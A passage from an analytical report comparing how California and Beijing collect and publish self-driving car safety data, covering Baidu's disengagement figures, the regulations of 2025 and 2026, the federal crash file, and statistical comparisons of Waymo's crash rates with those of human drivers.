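Several of these errors could favour either place. Beijing first opened roads outside the Fifth Ring Road, away from densely populated areas, which should have meant fewer disengagements, but a Quartz journalist who had ridden in a Pony.ai car in the city saw how unpredictably other people drove. Beijing's cars may have run older software than California's because companies had to reapply after an upgrade, but the track tests may have let companies fix faults that would have appeared on the road in California. Nobody outside Baidu could tell whether these effects cancelled out.

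The 423 disengagements fit California's definition, which is narrower than Beijing's. If they made up 14% of all exits from autonomous mode, as in Beijing's figures for 2019, the same driving would have produced about 3,000 disengagements under Beijing's definition.

The following year's data show that the method is unreliable. Baidu drove about 754,000 km in Beijing in 2019. That distance implies about 2,280 disengagements at Baidu's 2018 Californian rate, but only 26 at its 2019 Californian rate of one per 18,050 miles (29,049 km). An analyst in early 2020 could have defended either figure, since Quartz had used the 2018 rate and the 2019 rate was more recent.

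The estimate made it plausible that Beijing's authority knew of hundreds of takeovers and had published none of them, which is a good reason to ask for the data. It could not show whether Baidu's cars drove better in Beijing or in California, because it was based on the assumption that they drove equally well in both.

### Six disengagements in 108,300 miles

In February 2020 Baidu became the first Chinese company to rank first in California's disengagement reports, with six disengagements in 108,300 miles. Pandaily's *Chinese Companies Among Best Performers in California DMV's Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Reports* says Baidu's rate fell from 4.86 to 0.055 disengagements per 1,000 miles in a year, a factor of 88.

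The table compares this with the other leading companies. The distances and counts for Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, come from The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California* (2020). The counts for 2018 are calculated from the published rates and distances. The intervals account only for random variation.

| Company and year | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | 95% interval |
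|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2018 | 18,093 | 88 | 4.86 | 3.9–6.0 |
| Baidu, 2019 | 108,300 | 6 | 0.055 | 0.02–0.12 |
| Pony.ai, 2018 | 16,355 | 16 | 0.98 | 0.56–1.6 |
| Pony.ai, 2019 | 174,845 | 27 | 0.15 | 0.10–0.22 |
| Waymo, 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | 0.076 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Cruise, 2019 | 831,039 | 68 | 0.082 | 0.06–0.10 |

Baidu's first place could be due to chance, because its interval in the last column contains all of Waymo's and Cruise's. If Baidu's cars had exactly the same disengagement rate as Waymo's, they would still have recorded six or fewer disengagements over the distance they drove about 29% of the time.

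Chance can't explain the fall in Baidu's disengagement rate from 2018 to 2019, however. At the 2018 rate, Baidu would have had about 527 disengagements in 2019 instead of six. The lowest plausible rate for 2018 is more than 30 times the highest plausible rate for 2019. The fall may reflect changes in the technology, the driving or how disengagements were counted.

Better technology surely accounts for part of Baidu's 88-fold improvement in one year, but Pony.ai and Waymo improved far less. Baidu credited the rapid expansion of its testing over three years. Pony.ai's disengagement rate fell by a factor of six between the same two reports. If Baidu's technology had improved by that much, other causes would still have to explain a factor of about 14, and some of Pony.ai's fall may also have had causes other than technology. Waymo's rate fell by only about a sixth that year, then more than halved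 in the next reports. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives 29,945 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,520 for Cruise in those later reports.

Easier driving is the obvious alternative explanation. Two anonymous industry insiders told TechNode that Baidu tested mostly in very simple traffic in Sunnyvale, a Silicon Valley suburb. Baidu replied that it tested in "diverse conditions" that included urban roads, left turns and avoiding pedestrians, and it denied using interstate highways. Baidu did not give the test locations in its report, so readers couldn't check either account. Cruise, by contrast, did all its Californian testing on the streets of San Francisco.

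A company could also keep its hardest tests out of California. Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on self-driving cars, said that to look even better he would do "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and his real testing elsewhere. There is no evidence that Baidu set out to do this, but in 2019 its cars drove more than four times as far in Beijing as in California. California's rules did not require it to report disengagements in Beijing.

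Baidu's disengagement rate had fallen in a similar way before. In its first report, covering the period up to November 2017, Baidu had 48 disengagements in 1,972 miles. It drove two-thirds of those miles in the final month with only nine disengagements, or one per 147 miles, compared with one per 17 miles before then. In 2019 its distance jumped again, sixfold, and its rate again fell sharply. This pattern could have come from software that had just become good enough to drive long distances, or from a decision to add many miles on roads the cars already handled well.

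Finally, Baidu may have changed what it counted or what it told its drivers to do. If a driver waits two seconds longer before intervening, the car will often correct itself, leaving no disengagement to report. Baidu's descriptions of causes contain too little detail to test this. Where Pony.ai described a driver intervening because another driver had recklessly cut into the lane, Baidu would write "perception discrepancy". Of the 27 disengagements Pony.ai reported, eight followed reckless driving by others and 11 followed poorly planned routes, while Baidu's six entries give little information beyond their number.

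### The argument over disengagement rates

The DMV objected to the ranking. In its 2019 and 2020 announcements, it warned that the reports are "not intended to compare one company with another" or to support broad conclusions about what the technology can do.

The companies with the most at stake went further and questioned the value of the data, according to Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020). Waymo pointed out that it had gained most of its real-world driving experience outside California. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, called the reports "woefully inadequate" for judging whether a car was ready for commercial use. These companies had an interest in discrediting a table that Baidu had just topped, but Baidu's self-driving division, Apollo, agreed that comparing companies by disengagement rate was "not that meaningful". Apollo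 thought the figures were better for following one company over time, though Baidu's own 88-fold fall suggests caution there too.

Abuelsamid called the metric "essentially worthless", partly because each company decides for itself when a driver should take over. Dmitry Polishchuk, who ran the self-driving project at the Russian company Yandex, gave VentureBeat an example. A car stops behind an obstacle blocking the lane, and the safety driver takes over after realising that the obstacle isn't going to move. One company may record this as a failure and another may not. Yandex published no disengagement figures and was waiting for an industry standard.

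A published ranking also rewards the wrong behaviour. A company gets a worse figure if it tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, which protects the public, or if it tests on the hardest streets, where it learns more. Incident reports from English hospitals had the same problem.

In *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2020 update*, Piekniewski (2020) conceded that California's numbers were flawed and easy to game, but plotted them anyway because they were "the only official numbers we get" about a huge corporate project on public roads. Beijing's reports support his point, because they gave outsiders little to rank except distance. Press accounts therefore ranked companies by distance, which measures the size of a test programme. California's reports at least contained enough detail to show that Baidu's result was odd.

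The critics were right that the rates could not be used to rank companies, let alone countries, and California has since ended disengagement reporting. But the reports could still help regulators decide what to ask. A regulator who saw Baidu's rate fall 88-fold in a year could have asked the company for its routes, software versions and instructions to drivers in both years. In Beijing, only officials had enough data to notice such a change.

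## What California and Beijing collect and publish now

California and Beijing have both replaced the rules that produced the reports of 2018 to 2020. California's new regulations took effect on 28 April 2026 and ended disengagement reporting. Beijing's regulation took effect on 1 April 2025. Officials in both places can now learn a great deal about how self-driving cars perform, but neither set of rules guarantees the public enough data to compare California with Beijing.

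### Why California dropped disengagements

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the rule changed because disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". People who commented on the draft did not want companies to have to report routine events unrelated to safety.

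The old rule was narrower than the DMV's 2026 description of it. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, repeats the legal definition, which was limited to technical failures and takeovers needed for safety. The DMV's description is easier to defend for precautionary takeovers, since a nervous driver could nearly always say that safety required one. But a reader who relies on it will think that California used to count every exit from autonomous mode, as Beijing did.

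California also gave up a chance to connect the old figures with the new ones. The proposed rules had included monthly disengagement reports alongside the new measures, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. A year of reporting both would have shown how many of the old disengagements qualify under the new definitions. Instead, the last disengagement data appear to end in November 2025 and the new monthly reports began in late August 2026, so almost nine months have neither, and the two series can't be connected using published data.

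### What companies now report in California

The rules for tests are in the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, and those for commercial services are in the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies file five main kinds of report:

- System failures. These are malfunctions that prevent the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. During tests, companies report each one that made the test driver take over.
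- Immobilisations. A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely.
- Hard braking. The system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by at least 3 m/s (about 11 km/h), on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.
- Miles travelled in autonomous mode, for each vehicle.
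- Crashes, on the same form and to the same deadlines as the federal order.

A company's permit determines which reports it must file. The table is based on the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to companies. Level 3, 4 and 5 cars all drive themselves, but only Level 3 cars need a person in the driver's seat who is ready to take over.

| Report | Tests with a driver | Driverless tests | Commercial use |
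|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly, mainly Level 3 |
| Immobilisations | No | Monthly | Quarterly, mainly Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| Miles | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | Within days or monthly | Within days or monthly | Within days or monthly |

Companies must also file a report when nothing has happened, so the DMV can tell a month without failures from a missing file.

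Companies still have to use judgement when reporting system failures, but they now decide whether the system malfunctioned rather than whether safety required a takeover. If a test car with no broken parts starts to turn across oncoming traffic and the driver brakes, one company might call this a malfunction because the car wasn't driving reliably, while another might call it a bad decision by a working system. The new rule does close one loophole by requiring companies to report a failure even if a simulation predicts that it would have ended harmlessly. They must also give the time, the location to within about 11 metres, and a description of the cause that a non-technical reader can understand, so they could no longer just write "perception discrepancy", as Baidu used to.

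Immobilisation reports should give the DMV much better information. According to the California State Assembly, the department had been learning of such stops only from social media and the news. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority argued that emergency calls probably revealed only a fraction of them, because many happened late at night with few people around to notice. The number of recorded immobilisations will therefore jump even if cars get stuck no more often than before. The definition also leaves out some stops the public would expect it to include. When a power cut in December 2025 knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights, Waymo cars stopped in the road but eventually finished their trips. A car that waits in a lane and then drives off by itself probably doesn't count.

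Hard braking takes the least judgement to identify, because a computer can detect it from the car's speed. It matters partly because other drivers run into cars that brake without warning. The Assembly's paper cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Because a car should brake hard in some situations, such as when a child runs into the road, companies must report what the system identified as the reason for braking, including "no recognized object", and how quickly the car was approaching it.

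A rate of hard braking is difficult to calculate because the count covers only roads with limits of 35 mph or more, while the regulations require companies to report their miles on all public roads together. Suppose two companies each report 10 events in 100,000 miles, but the first did 80% of its driving on the faster roads and the second did 20%. Their published rates would be identical, even though the second company's cars braked hard four times as often on those roads, at 50 events per 100,000 miles compared with 12.5.

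Hard-braking reports also stop when a company moves from testing to commercial service, where much of the driving now takes place. Companies testing in California together drove about 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo alone drove 32.3 million miles with passengers between 2023 and September 2025.

### What reaches the public

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) quotes its director, Steve Gordon, as saying the new rules enhance "public safety and transparency". The rules set deadlines for companies to report to the DMV, but none of the reporting sections requires the DMV to publish what it receives. Companies must supply a version of their data with trade secrets and other confidential business information redacted, and this version "may be subject to disclosure" under the state's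 public records law. An outsider may therefore have to request the data, and companies decide first what to redact.

Some information is available from other sources. The federal crash file is public, and the DMV gets the full reports behind it. The law firm Covington notes that the regulations leave in place the separate requirements of the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxi companies. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks filings to the commission, lists quarterly data for the first half of 2026, but the data contain redactions and some submissions are incomplete.

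The old reports let outsiders see changes in a company's record. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog calculated from the 2025 data that Nuro, which is partnering with Uber on a robotaxi service, averaged 646 miles per disengagement, down from 2,044 the year before. The drop could have come from harder tests or worse software.

### The order against Waymo

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways because of particular incidents. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and recurring entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes another incident, on Highway 280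 in San Francisco, in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

The ban applies only to California, but Waymo stopped driving on freeways in all its markets, Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company had already halted freeway rides in the state once that year. KQED reported in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

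California's legal test for an imminent hazard is whether there is a substantial likelihood that someone may be severely injured if the DMV waits for an investigation to finish. It doesn't involve a rate. The regular reports might not have revealed the problem, because a commercial robotaxi that drives into a construction zone, hits nothing and drives out again has not crashed or become immobilised, and its operator doesn't have to report hard braking. But since July 2026 police officers have been able to issue notices of traffic violations by automated cars, which companies must pass on to the DMV within 72 hours. The department can also demand video, software versions, a list of all similar incidents and other details after a credible report from the public or on a public platform.

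It was reasonable to act on the incidents without first estimating a rate. Cars in one fleet tend to share software, so a fault that sends three of them into a work zone can recur wherever a crew closes a lane, and Waymo's earlier fixes had not stopped it. Estimating a rate would have left road workers exposed to the risk for longer, and it would have required freeway mileage, which companies don't have to report separately.

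The ban is much weaker evidence for comparing countries. It doesn't show how often Waymo's cars enter construction zones, or whether robotaxis in Beijing do so more often. Whether a regulator can impose such a ban also depends on its powers. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to get Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. Now the DMV can restrict a company's roads, hours or fleet size. If California starts imposing more restrictions, the new powers alone may explain the increase.

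### Beijing's regulation

The standing committee of Beijing's municipal people's congress adopted the city's autonomous vehicle regulation, *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例*, on 31 December 2024. It covers cars at Levels 3 to 5. Under it, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology manages road tests, the transport department oversees pilot services, and the traffic police handle crashes.

Article 19 requires the city government to build a single platform and companies to upload data to it on how their vehicles operate. It leaves the choice of data and how often companies must send them to other national and municipal rules. Companies running pilot services must also monitor their vehicles in real time, keep operating records and submit them to the transport department. Depending on what companies upload, officials could calculate quantities that no company has reported. For example, if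 the data include speed several times a second, officials could apply California's definition of hard braking to Beijing's cars.

Article 31 requires the driver, the safety officer in the car or the person monitoring it remotely to report a crash promptly to the traffic police. If the crash caused only minor property damage and nobody disputes the facts or the cause, the parties may settle it between themselves. If a robotaxi scrapes a parked van and the van's owner accepts payment, the police may never hear of it, although the uploaded data might still show the impact. In California the operator might have to report the same scrape. This difference alone would make Beijing look safer in a comparison of minor crashes, but it should have less effect on a comparison of crashes with injuries.

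Article 32 requires companies to give the police evidence about a crash, and to supply an account of how it happened or a full analysis if the authorities ask. Officials could learn more about a serious crash from these than from any standard form. But if they request analyses for only some crashes, the collection will reflect which crashes they chose. Article 33 sets out what the driver or safety officer should do in a breakdown or other dangerous situation, such as taking over, slowing down or parking out of the way. It doesn't require anyone to report the event, but Article 40 separately requires companies to report emergencies.

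China's national rules help determine what companies upload and how the police investigate crashes, and they govern transfers of vehicle data abroad. A foreign regulator who wants the raw data behind a Beijing company's safety claims would therefore have to deal with those rules as well as the company.

Article 34 provides for publication. Each year the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology and other departments must assess the city's self-driving activities, report to the city government and publish the report. It must cover:

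- how the city has carried out its measures to support self-driving cars
- whether the roads open to the cars suit the state of the technology and the industry
- effects on traffic, travel habits, the car industry and technology
- other matters that need reporting

The list doesn't include crashes, disengagements or distance. The authorities could report them under the last item, and the city's report for 2018 did give each company's distance. But a report with no safety figures would still satisfy the article. The authorities may use the report's conclusions to change which roads are open to the cars, so they could open a street to robotaxis based on an assessment whose safety evidence residents can't check.

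### Which quantities someone could compare today

The table sets out what the two authorities receive and whether officials who shared their data could make a valid comparison.

| Quantity | California | Beijing | Comparison by officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with injuries, per km | Federal crash form and miles | Police reports and operating data | Probably, if the uploads include distance |
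| Minor crashes, per km | Many, on the federal form | Missing from police records if the parties settled | Unreliable without checking the uploads |
| Takeovers during tests | Only after a system failure | Every exit, with its cause, if the 2020 test rules still apply | Possible after sorting by cause |
| Immobilisations | Driverless cars stuck in a lane | No separate category in the regulation | Only from detailed vehicle data |
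| Hard braking | Test cars on faster roads | No separate category in the regulation | Only from detailed speed data |
| Traffic violations | Police notices to companies | Police records | Weak, because enforcement differs |

Outsiders may not be able to make any of these comparisons, because neither authority has to publish both the events and the exposure. Comparing one company's record in the two places has also become harder. Pony.ai, which used to test in both, has moved its operations out of California, according to the California State Assembly.

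### How officials can know more while the public knows less

New rules can raise the share of events that an authority learns about and still lower the capture share, if the authority publishes fewer of them. Suppose an authority used to hear of half of all failures and published every one it heard of. Under new rules, it hears of 95% but publishes only the 10% of those that lead to an official order or a court case. The capture share falls from 50% to 9.5%, so the public sees less than a fifth of what it used to see, even though officials hear of almost twice as many failures.

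The published events are also unrepresentative, because outsiders are most likely to hear about failures that someone filmed or that led to a ban. A comparison of two cities based on these events would mostly reflect how many people in each city film robotaxis and how readily officials there announce penalties.

There are good reasons to withhold some details. A location accurate to 11 metres, together with a time, could reveal where a passenger lives. California lets companies leave out the date, time and location of immobilisations and system failures in privately owned cars. Detailed failure descriptions could also help competitors. But calculating a crash rate doesn't require these details. Each authority could publish every company's quarterly crash counts by severity, and the distance it drove on freeways and other roads, without revealing individual trips.

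### Accepting test results from elsewhere

Comparability is a practical problem for officials applying Article 25 of Beijing's regulation. If a company has tested, or is testing, in another administrative region and applies to carry out similar activities in Beijing, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology may simplify its approval based on the conditions and results of those tests. "Administrative region" most naturally means another Chinese city or province, and the regulation separately promotes mutual recognition with Tianjin and Hebei. But an official would face the same difficulty with results from abroad.

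A company new to Beijing may look better than those already testing there only because the city where it tested before recorded fewer of its failures. A company could also do its first tests in the city with the easiest roads or the laxest reporting, then present its good results in Beijing.

The case for Article 25 is that repeating tests takes time and money, and officials may learn little from it, especially if both cities use the same forms. A mistake would not immediately put a weak system into service, because a car still has to pass a safety assessment before joining a pilot, which may involve expert review or an approved testing laboratory. But the car would already be on public roads by then, so the shortcut poses some risk to other road users.

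California has a stricter version of the same idea for heavy trucks. Before commercial driverless use, a manufacturer must complete 500,000 test miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one. Up to 400,000 miles at each stage may come from other jurisdictions, but only if the manufacturer supplies all the reports California would have required, including those on system failures, hard braking and crashes. The California DMV therefore receives event counts based on its own definitions, along with the number of miles driven. The crash reports are copies of those sent to the federal regulator, so the arrangement works much better for tests in Texas than for tests in China.

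Beijing could attach a similar condition to Article 25 by asking applicants to report their earlier tests again on its own forms. The bureau would still need to check that the other city's roads were comparable and that the company had kept complete logs. If a company can't provide records of the individual events, its low failure count elsewhere is a poor reason to shorten the approval process.

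## Comparing crash rates of robotaxi services

Crashes are easier to compare than disengagements, which depend on when each company tells its test drivers to take over. A crash also usually leaves damage, injuries or an insurance claim. The United States publishes national data on crashes involving automated cars, and Waymo, the country's largest robotaxi operator, publishes its mileage. For Chinese services, outsiders have little more than company claims and the crashes that someone happened to film.

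### The US crash file

The current version of the federal order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers only crashes on public roads in the United States. It will lapse in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it, unless the agency renews it.

Robotaxi companies have two deadlines:

- Within five days of learning about it, they must report any crash that involved a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag, a tow-away or a vulnerable road user. The injured person need not have been in the robotaxi.
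- By the 15th of the following month, they must report other crashes that caused more than $1,000 of property damage. Cheaper crashes count too if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object.

A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million. Unlike California, NHTSA no longer asks for a report when there have been no incidents.

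The $1,000 threshold caused a break in series in June 2025, because companies previously had to report damage of any amount. It also changed the mix of reported crashes. If another driver taps a stationary robotaxi and does $500 of damage, the company no longer has to report the crash, but it still does if the robotaxi taps the other car. An analyst who compares minor crashes before and after the change could wrongly conclude that robotaxis had started hitting things more often.

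Redactions limit what readers can learn about individual cases. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports on deaths in cars using Tesla's driver assistance. Autopilot and FSD are different products, but the automation version is one of three fields that a company can ask NHTSA to withhold.

The California State Assembly counted 927 crashes that automated-vehicle companies had reported in the 12 months before June 2026. Since 2021, companies had reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, of which 183 were minor and seven serious. California had 1,352 of all reported crashes, Arizona 435 and Texas 237.

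None of these totals gives a rate, since most of the companies don't publish their mileage. Mileage is also growing fast. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). By June 2026 its total for the same areas was 262.7 million, more than a third of it driven in the previous six months. Crash counts could rise steeply over such a period even if the cars were getting safer.

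### Robotaxi crashes in China

China appears to have no public counterpart to NHTSA's crash file. Beijing's annual report on self-driving cars doesn't have to include crashes, and operators choose what else to release. Baidu tells investors each quarter how many rides its Apollo Go service has provided. In 2024 it said the service's accident rate was one-fourteenth that of human drivers. To check this, a reader would need the number of crashes and the distance driven by both groups, and would have to know whether "accident" meant the same thing for each.

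Two Apollo Go crashes became widely known through pictures and videos on social media. In July 2024 a car hit a pedestrian in Wuhan, and Baidu said that the contact was slight and that the pedestrian had crossed against the light. In August 2025 a car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing.

Both crashes would have belonged in the federal file if they had happened in the United States. The Wuhan crash would have required a report within five days because the car struck a pedestrian, however lightly. The Chongqing crash involved only one vehicle, so even low-cost damage would have qualified, and the car probably would have counted as towed because it had to be hauled out of a pit.

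A list of filmed crashes cannot replace such a file. If a foreign regulator finds two crashes in the Chinese press and 927 in the American total, it can learn almost nothing about the cars from the difference.

### Which crashes to count

Counting every contact gives the most events, but those events are the hardest to compare with other data. Waymo estimates that 41% of its federally reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Such crashes normally leave a dent or a scratch, and human drivers rarely report them, so nobody has a reliable human rate for comparison.

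An independent study shows how much the choice of which crashes to count matters. For IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Eric Teoh and other researchers reviewed the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of redundant records, then dropped incidents that weren't real crashes, didn't happen on public roads or didn't involve the automation. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. They counted a crash as reportable if an air bag had deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and still left the scene.

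Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. If 22% of Waymo's driverless crashes were reportable, as in the whole sample, its cars would have had about 300 crashes in total. Comparing all 300 with police records of human crashes would make Waymo's cars appear to crash about 50% more often than people.

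Severe crashes are better reported but rarer. The IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes go unreported, compared with a third of crashes with injuries. The table uses Waymo's published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages, and the intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
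|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Three serious crashes are enough to show a difference from human drivers because the difference is so large, but they are too few to help much in comparing Waymo with another robotaxi service. At Waymo's rate, a rival that drove 100 million miles would have about one such crash on average, and about a one-in-three chance of having none. It would average about 29 crashes with air bag deployments, so a count of 15 or 60 would be evidence that its rate differs from Waymo's.

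Waymo hasn't driven far enough to get a statistically significant result for deaths alone, so it combines them with serious injuries. Including deaths also matters because a car that tended to kill people instead of injuring them would look safe if an analyst counted only the serious injuries that people survived.

The count of serious crashes also depends on whether Waymo can get police reports. Waymo starts with crashes in which someone alleged a serious or fatal injury, then requests the police report to confirm it. If the report doesn't arrive in time, Waymo marks the case as "unknown". Only three cases are confirmed, so two more would lower the reduction in serious crashes from 95% to 91%.

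Air bag deployments are probably the best starting point for an international comparison. The car can record them automatically, nobody has to judge how badly someone was hurt, and they are common enough to count. But different car models trigger air bags at different forces, and a car can badly injure a pedestrian without setting one off. A regulator should therefore also ask for reports of every crash that sent someone to hospital.

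### Matching distance, roads and drivers

The crashes and miles used to calculate a crash rate must come from the same kind of driving. Of the 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 25 happened with a person supervising the automation. Dividing all 89 by the driverless mileage would have shown a reduction in the crash rate of about 55% instead of 68%. Conversely, dividing only driverless crashes by all the miles a company has driven makes a service look safer than it is. The IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which volunteers its driverless mileage.

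The units must match too. Two cars that hit each other produce one crash but two crashed vehicles. For 2022, Waymo cites 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That comes to 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi operator counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. Official statistics often give only the number of crashes, and using the crash rate instead would make the operator look almost twice as bad as it should.

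Crash rates depend heavily on the roads, even within one country. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, after adjusting for where its own cars drive. It divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the share of Waymo's driving there. Robotaxis concentrate on busy districts, so an unweighted city average could set the human benchmark too low.

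Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages. Its comparison also covers only surface streets, since its cars have driven too little on freeways. The comparison therefore excludes the incidents that led California to bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

Adjusting for fault is harder. The federal order counts crashes regardless of who caused them, including those to which a robotaxi contributed without touching anything. Waymo excludes these no-contact crashes from its comparison because police records list only vehicles that made contact. This treats robotaxis and human drivers equally, but it also leaves out crashes such as one in which a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a wall.

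The types of crash give some idea of who was responsible. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected at the human rate. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these made up almost half of all their injury crashes. The totals don't show how often the Waymo was the car in front.

Liability insurance claims come closer to measuring fault because they seek payment from the party that supposedly caused the harm. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. But countries differ in their laws on who pays and in how willing people are to claim. For an international comparison, it is safer to count all crashes and break them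 down by type than to count only those for which someone blamed the robotaxi.

### Waymo's studies and their critics

Waymo's figures are based on a series of peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. The most recent one Waymo cites, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. For each of eleven groups of crash types, it compares Waymo's crashes in the federal file with human drivers' crashes in state police records. The human data include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo used.

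The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer air bag deployments in such crashes (76% to 98%). The study was the first of a driverless service with enough data to draw statistical conclusions about air bag deployments and serious injuries.

The reduction in injury crashes has stayed about the same as mileage has grown. An earlier paper, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises, found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and Waymo now reports 82% fewer over 271.3 million.

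Waymo chose the outcomes, the benchmark and the adjustments, and it has a large financial stake in the result. Waymo says that companies must report these crashes by law, and that it publishes each crash's federal report number, its mileage by location and the data behind its benchmarks so that others can repeat the work. The IIHS study is better evidence than peer review because outside researchers sorted the reports themselves and still found a large reduction. But they relied on Waymo for the mileage, so if Waymo had overstated its driverless miles, both sets of results would be too favourable.

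Critics have also questioned whether the comparison is fair to human drivers:

- Human benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo argues that the status quo is the right comparison for measuring its effect on road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.
- Waymo's cars are newer than most. The insurance study checked this by comparing them with recent models, and the reductions barely changed, to 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.
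- Some robotaxis drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Waymo points out that air bags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and those crashes fell by about as much.
- Robotaxis drive in a limited range of places. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance.

The replies to the first three objections are fairly convincing, but the last objection remains a limit. Waymo's comparison covers mapped streets in warm American cities without much snow, so good results there are weak evidence about safety in snow, on freeways or in a city with very different traffic.

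When Waymo's crash rate is compared with that of human drivers, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the group with fewer miles, which is Waymo's. Waymo's calculations show that the uncertainty interval hardly changes once the human benchmark covers more than about 100 million miles. Critics who dismiss Waymo's mileage because it is tiny beside the trillions of miles that Americans drive each year are therefore wrong about the statistics.

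### Unreported human crashes

Waymo's comparison with human drivers needs a correction because robotaxi operators report nearly every injury crash and human drivers don't. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it divides the police-reported human rate by 0.68, which raises that rate by 47%. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or air bag deployments. No estimate exists of how many air bag crashes go unreported, but if some do, Waymo's real advantage is larger than it calculates.

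The next table shows injury crashes per million miles. The last column omits the correction, which is the same as assuming that the police record every injury crash.

| City | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Reduction without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 85% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 49% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 76% |
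| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 81% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 74% |

Even without the correction, Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers in every city, but the size of the reduction depends on the 32% estimate, especially in Los Angeles. Waymo also concedes that a national estimate may be wrong for a particular city.

Figures for a single city can be uncertain. One study found that Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes was in San Francisco, but the IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent rules about which crashes are reportable to the police may explain the low figure. If San Francisco's police record a smaller share of minor crashes between human drivers, the recorded human crash rate there is too low and Waymo's advantage looks smaller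 than it is. The two studies also cover different years and outcomes, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### Dividing by the local human benchmark

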